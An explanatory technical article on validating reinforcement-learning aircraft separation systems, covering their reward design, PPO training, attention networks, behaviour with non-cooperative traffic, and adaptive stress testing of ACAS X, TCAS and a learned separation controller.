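# Validating learned aircraft separation systems: non-cooperative traffic and the limits of test coverage

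## How learned separation systems work and what counts as a failure

Separation assurance is the task of keeping aircraft at least a required distance apart by acting minutes before they would come too close. Air traffic controllers do most of this work today. They watch a block of airspace called a sector on a surveillance display and instruct pilots to change speed, heading or altitude. Since about 2018, several research groups have used deep reinforcement learning to train neural networks to do part of this job, with the networks improving by trial and error in a simulator. They want to automate it because companies plan fleets of delivery drones and electric air taxis, which would make traffic denser, and one controller can handle only a limited number of aircraft at a time.

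Many of these designs advise only speed changes, and every aircraft runs a copy of the same trained network. The published results are very good, some close to perfect, but they come mostly from simulated traffic in which every aircraft's behavior fits the software's assumptions. Real airspace also contains aircraft that fly erratically, that ignore others, or that no receiver can pick up. Anyone approving such a system needs to know how much simulation can establish about how it will handle those aircraft.

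### Where separation assurance sits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, lists them in a paper on ICAO's operational concept as strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. Strategic conflict management is done well in advance, through schedules, route design and limits on how many aircraft may enter an area. Separation provision, also called separation assurance, deals with particular aircraft over the next few minutes. Collision avoidance, the last layer, takes over when separation has failed.

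An airliner's last layer of protection is an onboard system, either the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) or its successor ACAS X, which directs the pilots to climb or descend. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes how this system issues coordinated vertical commands if speed advice cannot resolve the situation in time. A failure of the separation layer can therefore happen without a collision, but it uses up a margin that the designers of the last layer were counting on.

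The required distance depends on where the aircraft are and how well the ground can track them. Airservices Australia, the country's air navigation provider, gives 5 nautical miles (9,260 m) for aircraft at the same altitude in controlled en route airspace and 3 nautical miles in the terminal area around an airport. Aircraft far enough apart vertically may come closer horizontally. According to *Separation Standards*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, an authority may cut the horizontal minimum to 3 nautical miles where surveillance is good enough, and may also require more than 5. The US regulator, the FAA, also ties distance to data quality. Under its *Section 5. Radar Separation*, a controller using one particular reduced separation must start moving to 5 miles, or to vertical separation, as soon as either aircraft's position stops coming from the approved sensor.

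### Three grades of failure

Aziz and Wei distinguish three events. A *conflict* is a predicted breach of the separation minimum within some look-ahead time, assuming both aircraft keep their present course and speed. A *loss of separation* is an actual breach. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) is an approach so close that whether the aircraft hit each other is largely a matter of luck.

Research papers use these terms more loosely. Brittain and Wei (2019), in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, define a conflict as two aircraft being less than 3 nautical miles apart, which is an actual loss of separation. They study en route airspace, where the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles, so two aircraft passing 4 nautical miles apart count as a success under their definition. The NMAC threshold also varies between studies. Aziz and Wei use 500 feet (about 150 m), while Sharifi, Kim and colleagues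 (2026) use 100 m for delivery drones in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. NMAC rates from different studies should not be compared without checking the distances used.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Brittain and Wei built the first system in a family of designs. Each aircraft in that system repeats the same cycle every 12 seconds of simulated time.

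The cycle starts with the *state*, a list of numbers that describes the aircraft's own speed, acceleration and distance to go, and the same quantities for a few aircraft nearby. The *policy*, which is a neural network, turns the list into three probabilities, one for each available *action*: fly at the minimum cruise speed, keep the current speed, or fly at the maximum. The aircraft draws one action according to those probabilities. The simulator then moves all the traffic forward by 12 seconds and returns a *reward*, a single number that depends on the distance d to the nearest aircraft in nautical miles:

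- −1 if d is below 3
- −0.1 + 0.005 × d if d is between 3 and 10
- 0 if d is 10 or more

Suppose the nearest aircraft is 6 nautical miles away on a crossing route and the gap shrinks by one mile per step. If the controlled aircraft holds its speed, the next four distances are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the rewards are −0.075, −0.080, −0.085 and −1. Training adds up these rewards, multiplying each by 0.99 for every step after the first, so later rewards count slightly less. The total is about −1.21. If slowing down at the start had kept the gap at 5 nautical miles for all four steps, the total would have been about −0.30. The first reward is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the later steps. This is how a policy can learn to act early without being given a rule to do so.

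Training is meant to produce a policy with the highest expected total reward. A loss of separation carries a large penalty, but nothing forbids it. Brittain and Wei's abstract mentions a "safety guarantee", but the method does not provide one.

### Proximal policy optimisation

These systems train the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The network outputs a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the total reward to expect from the current state (the critic). After a batch of simulated flights, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's estimate. The difference is the *advantage* A, which is positive if the action turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar states and those with a negative advantage less probable.

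Earlier algorithms of this type had a weakness. One large adjustment, made on the strength of an unrepresentative batch, could ruin a policy that had been working. PPO limits the benefit of large adjustments. Let ζ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The algorithm maximises the average of

min( ζ × A, clip(ζ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" cuts ζ off at the two limits and Brittain and Wei set ε to 0.2. If the network used to slow down in some state with probability 0.30, and slowing down worked well, the objective improves until that probability reaches 0.36 and then goes flat. If slowing down worked badly, the credit for avoiding it stops at 0.24. A further small bonus for randomness keeps the network from settling on one habit too soon.

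All of this makes training steadier. It has no bearing on how the finished policy behaves in states that training rarely produced.

### One network for every aircraft

If every aircraft trained its own network, each would be adapting to neighbours whose behaviour kept changing, and learning often fails under those conditions. Brittain and Wei avoided this problem with centralised learning and decentralised execution. All aircraft contribute their experience to a single network during training, and in flight each aircraft runs its own copy on its own observations. Two aircraft in a sector may act differently because their states differ, but they follow the same rule.

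The reward is also local. Two aircraft that come too close both receive the penalty, and the rest of the traffic does not.

Training took place in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology that can run much faster than real time and limits each aircraft to the speeds its type can fly. Most of the later systems also use it. In the 2019 experiments, 30 aircraft entered the sector at random intervals. All were Boeing 747-400s, and none could leave its route.

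The 2019 network's input had a fixed length, with room for only the three nearest aircraft, and the designers had to choose that number in advance. The same two researchers later used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads in the neighbouring aircraft one at a time, furthest first, and so accepts any number of them. The order matters because an LSTM tends to retain most about whatever it read last, which here is the nearest aircraft. But the nearest aircraft is not always the most important one, since it may be about to clear the intersection while another further out will arrive there at the same time as one's own aircraft.

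Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, replaced the LSTM with *attention*. Their system has the name D2MAV-A. For each neighbour i the network computes a score from the aircraft's own state s and the neighbour's state h, using a table of weights W that training adjusts:

score = sᵀ W hᵢ

The attention layer raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. It then averages the neighbours' states using these weights. With three neighbours that score 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth neighbour appears with a score of 2, the weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. The result is a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on how many neighbours there are, so the rest of the network can take it as input. Designers don't have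 to fix a maximum number of neighbours or an order for them, and training determines which neighbours matter.

If a system summarizes intruders by averaging their data, ten nearly identical intruders give nearly the same summary as one when no other aircraft are nearby.

D2MAV-A also added a small penalty, 0.001, for every change of speed, to stop the constant stream of advice that the earlier policies had produced. (The paper prints 0.05 where the 2019 paper has 0.005 in the distance formula. That would turn the penalty for closeness into a bonus, and is presumably a misprint.)

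### The first results

Brittain and Wei tested the 2019 system on 200 simulated runs for each of two layouts. At a merging point, all 30 aircraft got through without losing separation in every run. In a sector with two intersections, an average of 29.99 of the 30 did. They report that the system resolved 99.97% of conflicts at the intersections, but that figure is 29.99 divided by 30, the share of aircraft that left the sector without losing separation. Nobody counted how many conflicts there would have been without the software. The reported standard deviation, 0.141, is what would result if a single pair of aircraft had lost separation in one of the 200 runs. They suggest that speed changes alone may not resolve some arrangements of traffic and that the system would then alert a human controller, but the policy they tested has no action for doing so.

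The 2020 tests covered three sectors, again with 200 runs each.

| Policy | Sector A | Sector B | Sector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2MAV-A (attention) | 29.99 | 30 | 30 |
| LSTM, sorted by distance | 29.95 | 29.61 | 29.57 |
| Fixed input, 5 nearest aircraft | 29.88 | 29.93 | 28.76 |
| Random actions | 17.77 | 10.36 | 17.45 |

*Average number of aircraft, out of 30, that left the sector without a loss of separation.*

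Under the random policy, which represents unmanaged traffic, breaches did occur, and almost every trained network removed nearly all of them. Most of the differences between designs amount to one or two aircraft out of 30.

Brittain and colleagues also sent between 10 and 100 aircraft through each sector without retraining, and performance stayed level. They present this as evidence that the approach does not depend on the number of aircraft. However, as they note, traffic density depends on the interval between arrivals, which did not change, so a run with 100 aircraft lasted longer than a run with 10 but was about as crowded.

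These figures, measured in 2019 and 2020, show that a shared network can learn to space traffic on known routes. The test runs used new random arrival times, but the routes, the aircraft type and the behaviour of every other aircraft were the same as in training.

### Designs that followed

*An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (Mollinga and van Hoof, 2020), which is separate from Brittain and Wei's line of work, describes a controller for aircraft that don't follow fixed routes and can fly to any point in three-dimensional airspace. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) kept attention but replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience. They also added climbing and descending to the available actions.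 Their system, SACD-A, flew simulated air taxis along stacked corridors over New York City, with up to about 200 in the air at once.

Aziz and Wei replaced a plain attention network with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and trained it on routes that crossed at random angles so that it would not memorise one layout. Over 1,000 test runs, their preferred version averaged 0.002 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per run, against 0.027 for an attention-only network. But which network did better depends on which failure is counted. With random routes, the transformer had fewer NMACs than the attention-only network but slightly more time in loss of separation, about 26 minutes per run against 25, summed over all pairs of aircraft. In that scenario, Aziz and Wei also let an aircraft's flight end early if it was in loss of separation and could slow to a stop, which may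 have lowered the NMAC count.

Sharifi and colleagues simulate two delivery companies that each train a private network instead of sharing one. The two fleets must still keep a safe distance from each other.

| System | Year | Actions | Decision every | Loss of separation below | NMAC below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittain and Wei | 2019 | minimum, current or maximum cruise speed | 12 s | 3 nmi | not counted |
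| Brittain and colleagues, D2MAV-A | 2020 | slow, hold, speed up | 12 s | 3 nmi | not counted |
| Brittain and colleagues, SACD-A | 2023 | the same, plus climb, descend, keep altitude | 4 s | not counted | 500 ft across and 100 ft vertically |
| Aziz and Wei | 2026 | slow, hold, speed up, in 5-knot steps | 1 s | 5 nmi | 500 ft |
| Sharifi and colleagues | 2026 | slow, hold, speed up | 3 s | 500 m | 100 m |

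### Two meanings of "non-cooperative"

Aviation engineers use "non-cooperative" in two senses, and the difference matters for every test of these systems.

In surveillance, a non-cooperative aircraft is one that does not broadcast its position. Many aircraft carry ADS-B, a transmitter that sends out their position and velocity at short intervals. Software that relies on these broadcasts cannot detect a glider without ADS-B or a drone whose transmitter has failed. In research on learned separation, the word usually refers to behaviour. Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications*, describe cooperative aircraft as those that actively try to avoid others, and non-cooperative aircraft as those not concerned with collision avoidance. A non-cooperative aircraft in this second sense may broadcast its position and still hold its speed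 into an intersection where the software relies on it to give way.

The systems above mostly assume that all traffic is cooperative. D2MAV-A takes the position and motion of every intruder as known, for instance from ADS-B, and Aziz and Wei assume error-free communication. An aircraft that does not broadcast never enters the state, so the policy cannot react to it. D2MAV-A also misses some aircraft that do broadcast. It records an aircraft's position as a route number and a distance to go, and it leaves out any aircraft that is not on the controlled aircraft's route or a conflicting one. It therefore cannot represent an intruder that crosses the sector away from all routes.

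Behaviour is the subtler problem, and it comes from the way the network is trained. Where two routes merge, for example, the shared network may settle over thousands of runs on a convention in which the aircraft slightly ahead speeds up and the one behind slows a little. Each manoeuvre is safe only because the other aircraft runs the same network and makes the matching one. If the aircraft ahead does not speed up, the usual slight slowing by the one behind is not enough. A few steps later, the aircraft behind is in a state that a well-trained population hardly ever produces, and the network's output there is unreliable. The network does encounter erratic traffic early in training, when the aircraft act almost at random. But PPO learns from what the current policy does, so the traffic it learns from becomes more orderly as the policy improves.

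This argument is based on the design, and some evidence supports it. Razzaghi and colleagues note that PPO policies for separation perform well in the environment they trained in, but that a slight change of environment can reduce their performance. In a more direct test, reported in their 2023 paper, Brittain and colleagues simulated traffic of 100 air taxis, some of which had no separation software and followed their flight plans. They call these aircraft non-cooperative. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of an NMAC with the software divided by the probability without it. When at least 95% of the aircraft carried SACD-A, the ratio was 0.05, a twentyfold reduction in NMAC probability, and SACD-A performed much better than a version of D2MAV-A that could also change altitude. When a quarter or more of the aircraft were unequipped, the older D2MAV-A policy did better.

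One possible explanation is that SACD-A had become more dependent on neighbours that follow the same policy. It had trained on 2.36 billion steps, against 256 million for D2MAV-A, and so had far more opportunity to refine its conventions. But the two systems also use different learning algorithms, and the experiment does not show which difference is responsible. An unequipped aircraft on a steady flight plan is also among the most predictable kinds of non-cooperative traffic, because it does not brake suddenly and is not flown to create conflicts.

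## Searching for likely failures: adaptive stress testing of collision avoidance systems

Testers can have a second learning algorithm fly an aircraft so as to create conflicts. The best-documented method of this kind is adaptive stress testing (AST), which NASA, university and FAA-sponsored researchers developed while validating ACAS X, so most of the published evidence concerns last-moment collision avoidance. However, the method requires very little knowledge of the software being tested, and Guo, Brittain and Wei extended it to learned separation software, with many adversarial aircraft at once, in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (2023).

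### Why random simulation rarely meets a failure

Collision avoidance systems are usually tested with Monte Carlo simulation. Testers draw a large number of encounters at random from an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft meet, and count how many end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). This works well for estimating the overall NMAC rate, but it is a slow way to learn how failures happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites nearly six million simulated encounters in which the probability of an NMAC with ACAS X was about 1.7 in 10,000. At that rate, testers must simulate about 5,700 encounters on average to find one NMAC, and far more to find the unusual kinds.

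Unusual failures are slow to appear in random simulation because they require several events to occur in sequence. Suppose an NMAC occurs only if the other pilot makes an unlikely control input in each of four particular seconds, and each input has a probability of 1 in 20. Random simulation produces that sequence once in 160,000 runs on average. A run with three of the four inputs comes close to failure. AST uses that information, whereas Monte Carlo simulation discards it and starts the next run from scratch.

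### The search as a decision problem

In the formulation of Lee and colleagues, a simulator contains the system under test and its environment. At each time step the environment is subject to a *disturbance* x, which can be anything random that the system does not control, such as wind, sensor noise or the way another pilot flies. A disturbance model gives the probability density p(x | s) of each disturbance in the simulator's current state s. In ordinary simulation, a random number generator draws the disturbances from this model. In AST, a reinforcement learning agent chooses them, and its reward is:

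- log p(x | s) at each step before the end of the run
- a constant R, zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) began with a reward of minus infinity for every run that did not end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). A miss of 600 feet scored the same as a miss of five miles, so until the agent happened on an NMAC, it was doing little more than random sampling. They then added the miss distance to the reward, so the agent got a higher reward for runs that came closer to an NMAC.

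The FAA supplied the ACAS X prototype as a compiled program with hidden internal memory, so the researchers could not save its state or set it directly. Instead, they had the agent choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so the simulator can return to any earlier situation by restarting and replaying the seeds that led there. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) clarifies that only the system under test is a black box. The simulator must output the probability of each disturbance, the miss distance, whether a failure has occurred and whether the run is over. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large precomputed table, but a neural network could replace the table without any change to the search.

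### Why the sum of logarithms gives the most likely failure

The probability of a sequence of disturbances is the product of the probabilities at each step, but reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

In this example, an intruder passes another aircraft after three seconds. Each second, its pilot holds course with probability 0.90, turns slightly towards the other aircraft with probability 0.08, or turns hard towards it with probability 0.02. One hard turn or two slight turns will cause an NMAC. R is zero and the miss distance is in feet.

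| The pilot's three seconds | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold, hold, hold | 0.729 | −0.32 | misses by 800 ft | −800.32 |
| slight, hold, hold | 0.0648 | −2.74 | misses by 600 ft | −602.74 |
| hard, hold, hold | 0.0162 | −4.12 | NMAC | −4.12 |
| slight, slight, hold | 0.00576 | −5.16 | NMAC | −5.16 |

*Invented figures. Logarithms are natural.*

The single hard turn has the highest total and is also the most probable way to reach an NMAC (a hard turn in the second or third second is equally probable). Every path that ends in failure receives the same R, so their totals differ only in the logarithms, and a larger product of probabilities always has a larger logarithm.

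This works only if the penalty for ending a run without an NMAC is large enough. If the miss distance were measured in nautical miles, the undisturbed run would score −0.32 − 0.13 = −0.45, better than any run with an NMAC, and the agent would learn not to disturb the aircraft. The method also needs a discount factor of exactly 1. With the 0.99 that Brittain and Wei used in training, late disturbances would count less than early ones, and the total would no longer correspond to the probability of the path.

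### Monte Carlo tree search

The ACAS X studies used Monte Carlo tree search to find the best sequence of seeds. The root of the tree is the starting position of the encounter, each branch is a seed, and each node is the situation that results from the seeds on the path to it.

Every iteration runs one encounter from beginning to end. The algorithm starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each node the seed with the highest value of

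Q + c × √( ln N / n )

where Q is the average total reward of the runs that took this seed from this node, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there, and c is a constant, which Lee and colleagues set to 100. Take a node with 22 visits and two seeds, one tried 20 times and the other twice. The second term is about 39 for the first seed and 124 for the other, so the algorithm picks the less-tried seed unless its average is more than 85 points worse. This keeps the search from settling too early on the first promising path.

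The algorithm has far too many possible seeds to try them all, so it adds a new one at a node only while the node has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, where N is the number of visits to that node. This limit allows about 4 seeds after 10 visits and 25 after 100, so the algorithm has to revisit seeds, which makes their averages more reliable. When the path leaves the part of the tree built so far, the algorithm adds a node and finishes the run with random seeds. It then uses the run's rewards to update the averages at every node on the path, and separately records the best run so far.

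With unlimited iterations this kind of search converges on the best path. The two-aircraft study allowed 2,000 iterations per encounter.

### Two and three aircraft with ACAS X

In these experiments, an NMAC means that two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically. ACAS X issues an *advisory*, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. All the aircraft carried ACAS X, and their sensors had no noise. Every pilot obeyed every advisory, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The agent controlled only how the pilots flew when they were not responding to an advisory. It could change their acceleration, turns and climbs, and the probability of each change came from an encounter model fitted to US radar data.

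Lee and colleagues searched from 100 two-aircraft starting positions drawn from the encounter model and found an NMAC from 18 of them. They sorted the results by hand, and in several the aircraft crossed in altitude at a particularly bad moment. In one example, ACAS X issues a climb advisory to one aircraft, but the two aircraft swap altitudes during the five seconds before its pilot responds. The aircraft therefore climbs towards the other from below. ACAS X reverses the advisory, the pilot takes another three seconds to react, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

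Other NMACs involved a fast turn that shortened the time available, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly accelerated vertically towards another just as they were about to pass. In others, the pilot manoeuvred strongly against the advisory during the response delay and then complied, though ACAS X still resolved most such cases. Few of the 18 NMACs had a single cause. In the altitude-crossing example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had already changed its climb rate twice.

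In the three-aircraft tests, the researchers spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them at its centre, so that without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search found a near mid-air collision from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these cases there was too little free airspace, because one aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above.

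The most informative failure was a deadlock among three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In the deadlock, all three receive contradictory messages and follow the same vertical rate, and they close on each other at nearly the same altitude even though each pilot does exactly as instructed. A test with only two aircraft could not reveal this failure.

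The 18% and 25% measure how often an adversary controlling the pilots could find a way to an NMAC within its computing budget, so they are not failure rates. Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time. The tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the budgets they tried.

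### Differential stress testing against TCAS

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS needs to know whether ACAS X fails anywhere that TCAS does not. Replaying known ACAS X failures with TCAS on board would give a partial answer, but the search that found them would have taken no account of how TCAS behaves. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran two copies of the simulator side by side on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The agent's reward has the following parts:

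- plus R if the ACAS X copy ends in an NMAC, or minus its miss distance if it does not
- minus R if the TCAS copy ends in an NMAC, or plus its miss distance if it does not
- the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both copies

The agent does best by bringing the ACAS X aircraft together while keeping the TCAS aircraft far apart. Each search took three hours on one processor, so covering 2,700 starting positions took close to a year of processor time. The researchers kept the ten best paths from each search. They later swapped the two systems and ran the study again.

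| Search for | Starting positions | Iterations from each | Positions that led to an NMAC | Paths with an NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X failures, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 | 18 |
| ACAS X failures, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 | 28 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 | 39 |

*The first two searches kept one path per starting position, the last two kept ten.*

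In one of the 28 ACAS X failures, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issues no advisory, and they pass safely. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they are moving too fast to do so before they cross in altitude. It then strengthens the original advisory, which now directs them back toward each other. In several other cases, TCAS succeeded because it alerted earlier. ACAS X alerts later by design, to reduce unnecessary alerts, and in encounters like these the delay can lead to failure.

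The TCAS failures look different. In one, the aircraft meet almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issues its advisories just as they cross vertically. TCAS then reverses the advisories, the pilots respond late, and the aircraft cross twice more, with the NMAC occurring at the third crossing. ACAS X alerts slightly earlier and does not change its initial decision. Lee and colleagues suggest that one reason may be its better tracking of the other aircraft's vertical speed, which both systems must estimate from altitude reports rounded to 25 feet.

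Lee and colleagues note that the search found 39% more NMACs for TCAS than for ACAS X, and they find it reassuring that random simulation also favours ACAS X. The number of starting positions, 22 against 10, is probably the better comparison, because the ten paths from one position can be slight variations of one failure. Both counts depend on how well the search performed as well as on how safe the systems are.

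### ACAS sXu and a neural-network adversary

ACAS sXu is the version of ACAS X for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype against a smaller threshold of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced the tree search with proximal policy optimisation, which also trains many of the separation systems, and report a significant improvement in AST's performance.

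Tree search produces a list of seeds for one starting position and has to be rerun for each new one. The new solver, policy optimisation, trains a network that takes in the current situation and outputs a disturbance, so experience from one encounter helps with the next and the trained adversary can start from any position. In slides that accompany *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) describe an ACAS sXu test in which the adversary controlled turns, vertical speed and forward acceleration, and the drones followed advisories after a one-second delay. The adversary caused a failure in 97% of attempts. Like the 18% for ACAS X, this figure measures the adversary's success, and drone operators should expect a far lower failure rate.

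Lipkis and colleagues give another reason to prefer a search that needs little guidance. When failures are rare, Monte Carlo testers often have to aim their simulations at situations they already suspect, so they can miss the unexpected problems that independent validation is meant to find.

### What the developers did with the findings

The researchers were on the ACAS X validation team and reported their results to the system's developers while the design was still changing. Differential stress testing became one of several tools the FAA used to validate the system. In September 2018, RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

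The ACAS X and TCAS teams already knew about the three-aircraft deadlock and were working on it. Finding it is good evidence that the search detects real design problems, but weaker evidence that it detects problems the designers have missed. Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X could intervene earlier to guard against sudden vertical manoeuvres, but pilots would then receive more alerts in encounters that were never dangerous, and such manoeuvres are extremely rare.

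The developers also knew that a pilot who accelerates hard against an advisory can cause an NMAC, and they wanted to see other failures, so Lee and colleagues added a large penalty to the differential search to steer it away from such cases. That was reasonable for improving the advisory logic, but a pilot flying against an advisory is the closest these experiments come to a non-cooperative aircraft. All the aircraft carried working collision avoidance systems and could detect one another, and every pilot eventually complied, so the ACAS X results are evidence about how cooperative encounters fail.

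### What "most likely" depends on

AST searches for the most likely failure under the disturbance model, so a modest change in the model can change the result. In the three-second example, suppose the probability of a hard turn is 0.005 instead of 0.02, and the probability of holding course rises to 0.915. The path with one hard turn then has a probability of 0.0042 and the path with two slight turns has a probability of 0.0059, so the path with two slight turns becomes the most likely failure, even though the system under test has not changed.

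The simulator in the ACAS X studies left out the warnings about nearby traffic that the real system gives pilots well before it issues an advisory. A pilot who has had that warning is less likely to swerve into the other aircraft, so Lee and colleagues say that sudden aggressive manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts.

The difficulty is greater for non-cooperative aircraft. The encounter model is based on radar recordings of ordinary traffic, which provide much less information about a drone with a failed transmitter or a pilot who ignores everyone else. Testers can still invent a disturbance model for such an aircraft and use it to search for failures. The software could fail in the ways they find, but the ranking of those failures by likelihood would reflect the testers' guesses.

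The likelihood values are also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give the altitude-crossing encounter a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is a probability density, not a negligibly small probability, and it depends on the units. Measuring turn rate in degrees instead of radians changes it by a factor of 57 at every step where the simulator draws a new turn rate. Lee and colleagues use these values to compare how likely encounters are relative to one another. Lipkis and Agogino reject even that use and warn that the values can make a system look exceptionally safe. Their position is stronger, at least for encounters of different lengths, because the values are then products of different numbers of terms.

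The value for one path also cannot be used as a measure of risk because it leaves out the other paths to an NMAC. In the three-second example, the most likely failure path has a probability of 0.016, but the probability of an NMAC by any path is 0.077, almost five times as high. A real encounter has vastly more variants of each failure, and their combined probability matters to a regulator. The value also leaves out the probability of the starting position. In one of the differential encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have reached the position where the search began.

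The search also may not find the most likely path to an NMAC, even under its own model. It returned no NMAC from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting positions, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was reachable or the search missed it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren and colleagues (2019) report that on a simulated driving problem, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by tree search, with fewer calls to the simulator. Lipkis and Agogino add that a search tends to return many versions of one failure, and that longer training makes this worse because the best results all converge on the same optimum. A second, quite different failure can then go unnoticed. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) places AST among the methods that cannot guarantee performance, because they do not cover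 every scenario.

Lipkis and Agogino have since tried to estimate the probability of failure from AST's output. Their method shifts the disturbance model towards a failure the adversary found, then runs many simulations with the shifted model. It weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the shifted one, so a failure that the shift made a thousand times more probable counts as a thousandth of a failure. They tested the method on a simplified runway problem with a known failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³, for which random simulation would need around 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. From ten million runs, they estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The weights can become unstable in problems with many variables or long runs, and in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC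 Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) replaced them with a more stable sampling method, which they tested on two simple problems. Both methods still assume that the disturbance model is correct, so an error in how it describes other pilots would also affect the estimated probability.

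## Stress tests of a learned system in dense traffic with non-cooperative aircraft

Guo and colleagues built Multi-Agent Hybrid Adaptive Stress Testing (MAHAST) to test learned separation software. It simulates 30 aircraft, compared with two or three in the ACAS X searches, and lets up to five of them work against the software throughout their flights. It can also change the speed limits for all aircraft. Two of the three researchers, Brittain and Wei, had designed the system they were testing, so the assessment was not independent.

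### Thirty aircraft and one crossing

The system under test is Brittain and Wei's 2019 design, which advises only on speed. In each run, 30 Airbus A320s enter a sector with two routes that cross once. They arrive 4, 5 or 6 minutes apart, with each gap equally likely. Aircraft cannot leave their routes, but every 12 seconds each one can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, within limits of 156 and 346 knots. Guo and colleagues chose 12 seconds because it is the longest time between radar updates in en route airspace.

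In these tests, every aircraft has access to the state of every other. Guo and colleagues point out that this makes failures harder to find, because the software has all the information it was designed to use. It also means that the adversaries are non-cooperative only in their behaviour, and are never hidden from the other aircraft.

The study counts failed aircraft, meaning those that have a "conflict" with another, which here means an actual loss of separation. The threshold of 3 nautical miles appears only in the formula that rewards the adversaries, but it matches the tested system's own reward and is presumably the failure criterion too. Each loss of separation normally adds two aircraft to the count. An adversary's flight ends at its first loss, so one adversary can hardly add more than two failed aircraft per episode, however dangerous it is.

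Guo and colleagues describe the traffic as high-density. An arrival every five minutes is 12 aircraft an hour, or 24 if each route has its own stream of arrivals. None of the MAHAST searches varies the arrival interval, although Guo, Brittain and Wei had noted in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) that it affects the task's difficulty.

### How the adversaries learn

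The adversaries learn by proximal policy optimisation, as the tested system did. Each one observes its own speed, acceleration, route, distance to the sector exit and distance to the crossing, along with the state of the five nearest aircraft. At every step it receives a reward that depends on the distance d to the closest aircraft, in nautical miles:

- 1 if d is below 3
- α + δ × d if d is between 3 and 10
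- 0 if d is 10 or more

Guo and colleagues say only that α and δ keep the reward between 0 and 1, but the exact values matter. If they are the tested system's own numbers with the signs reversed, α is 0.1 and δ is −0.005. An adversary 6 nautical miles from its nearest neighbour then receives 0.07 at every step, and after about 15 steps, or three minutes, it has received as much as it would for causing a loss of separation. Since a loss ends its flight, it would do best to follow another aircraft closely for as long as possible and cause a loss only at the end, although by waiting it risks not causing one at all. The ACAS X reward avoided this problem because it counted the miss distance once, at the end of the run.

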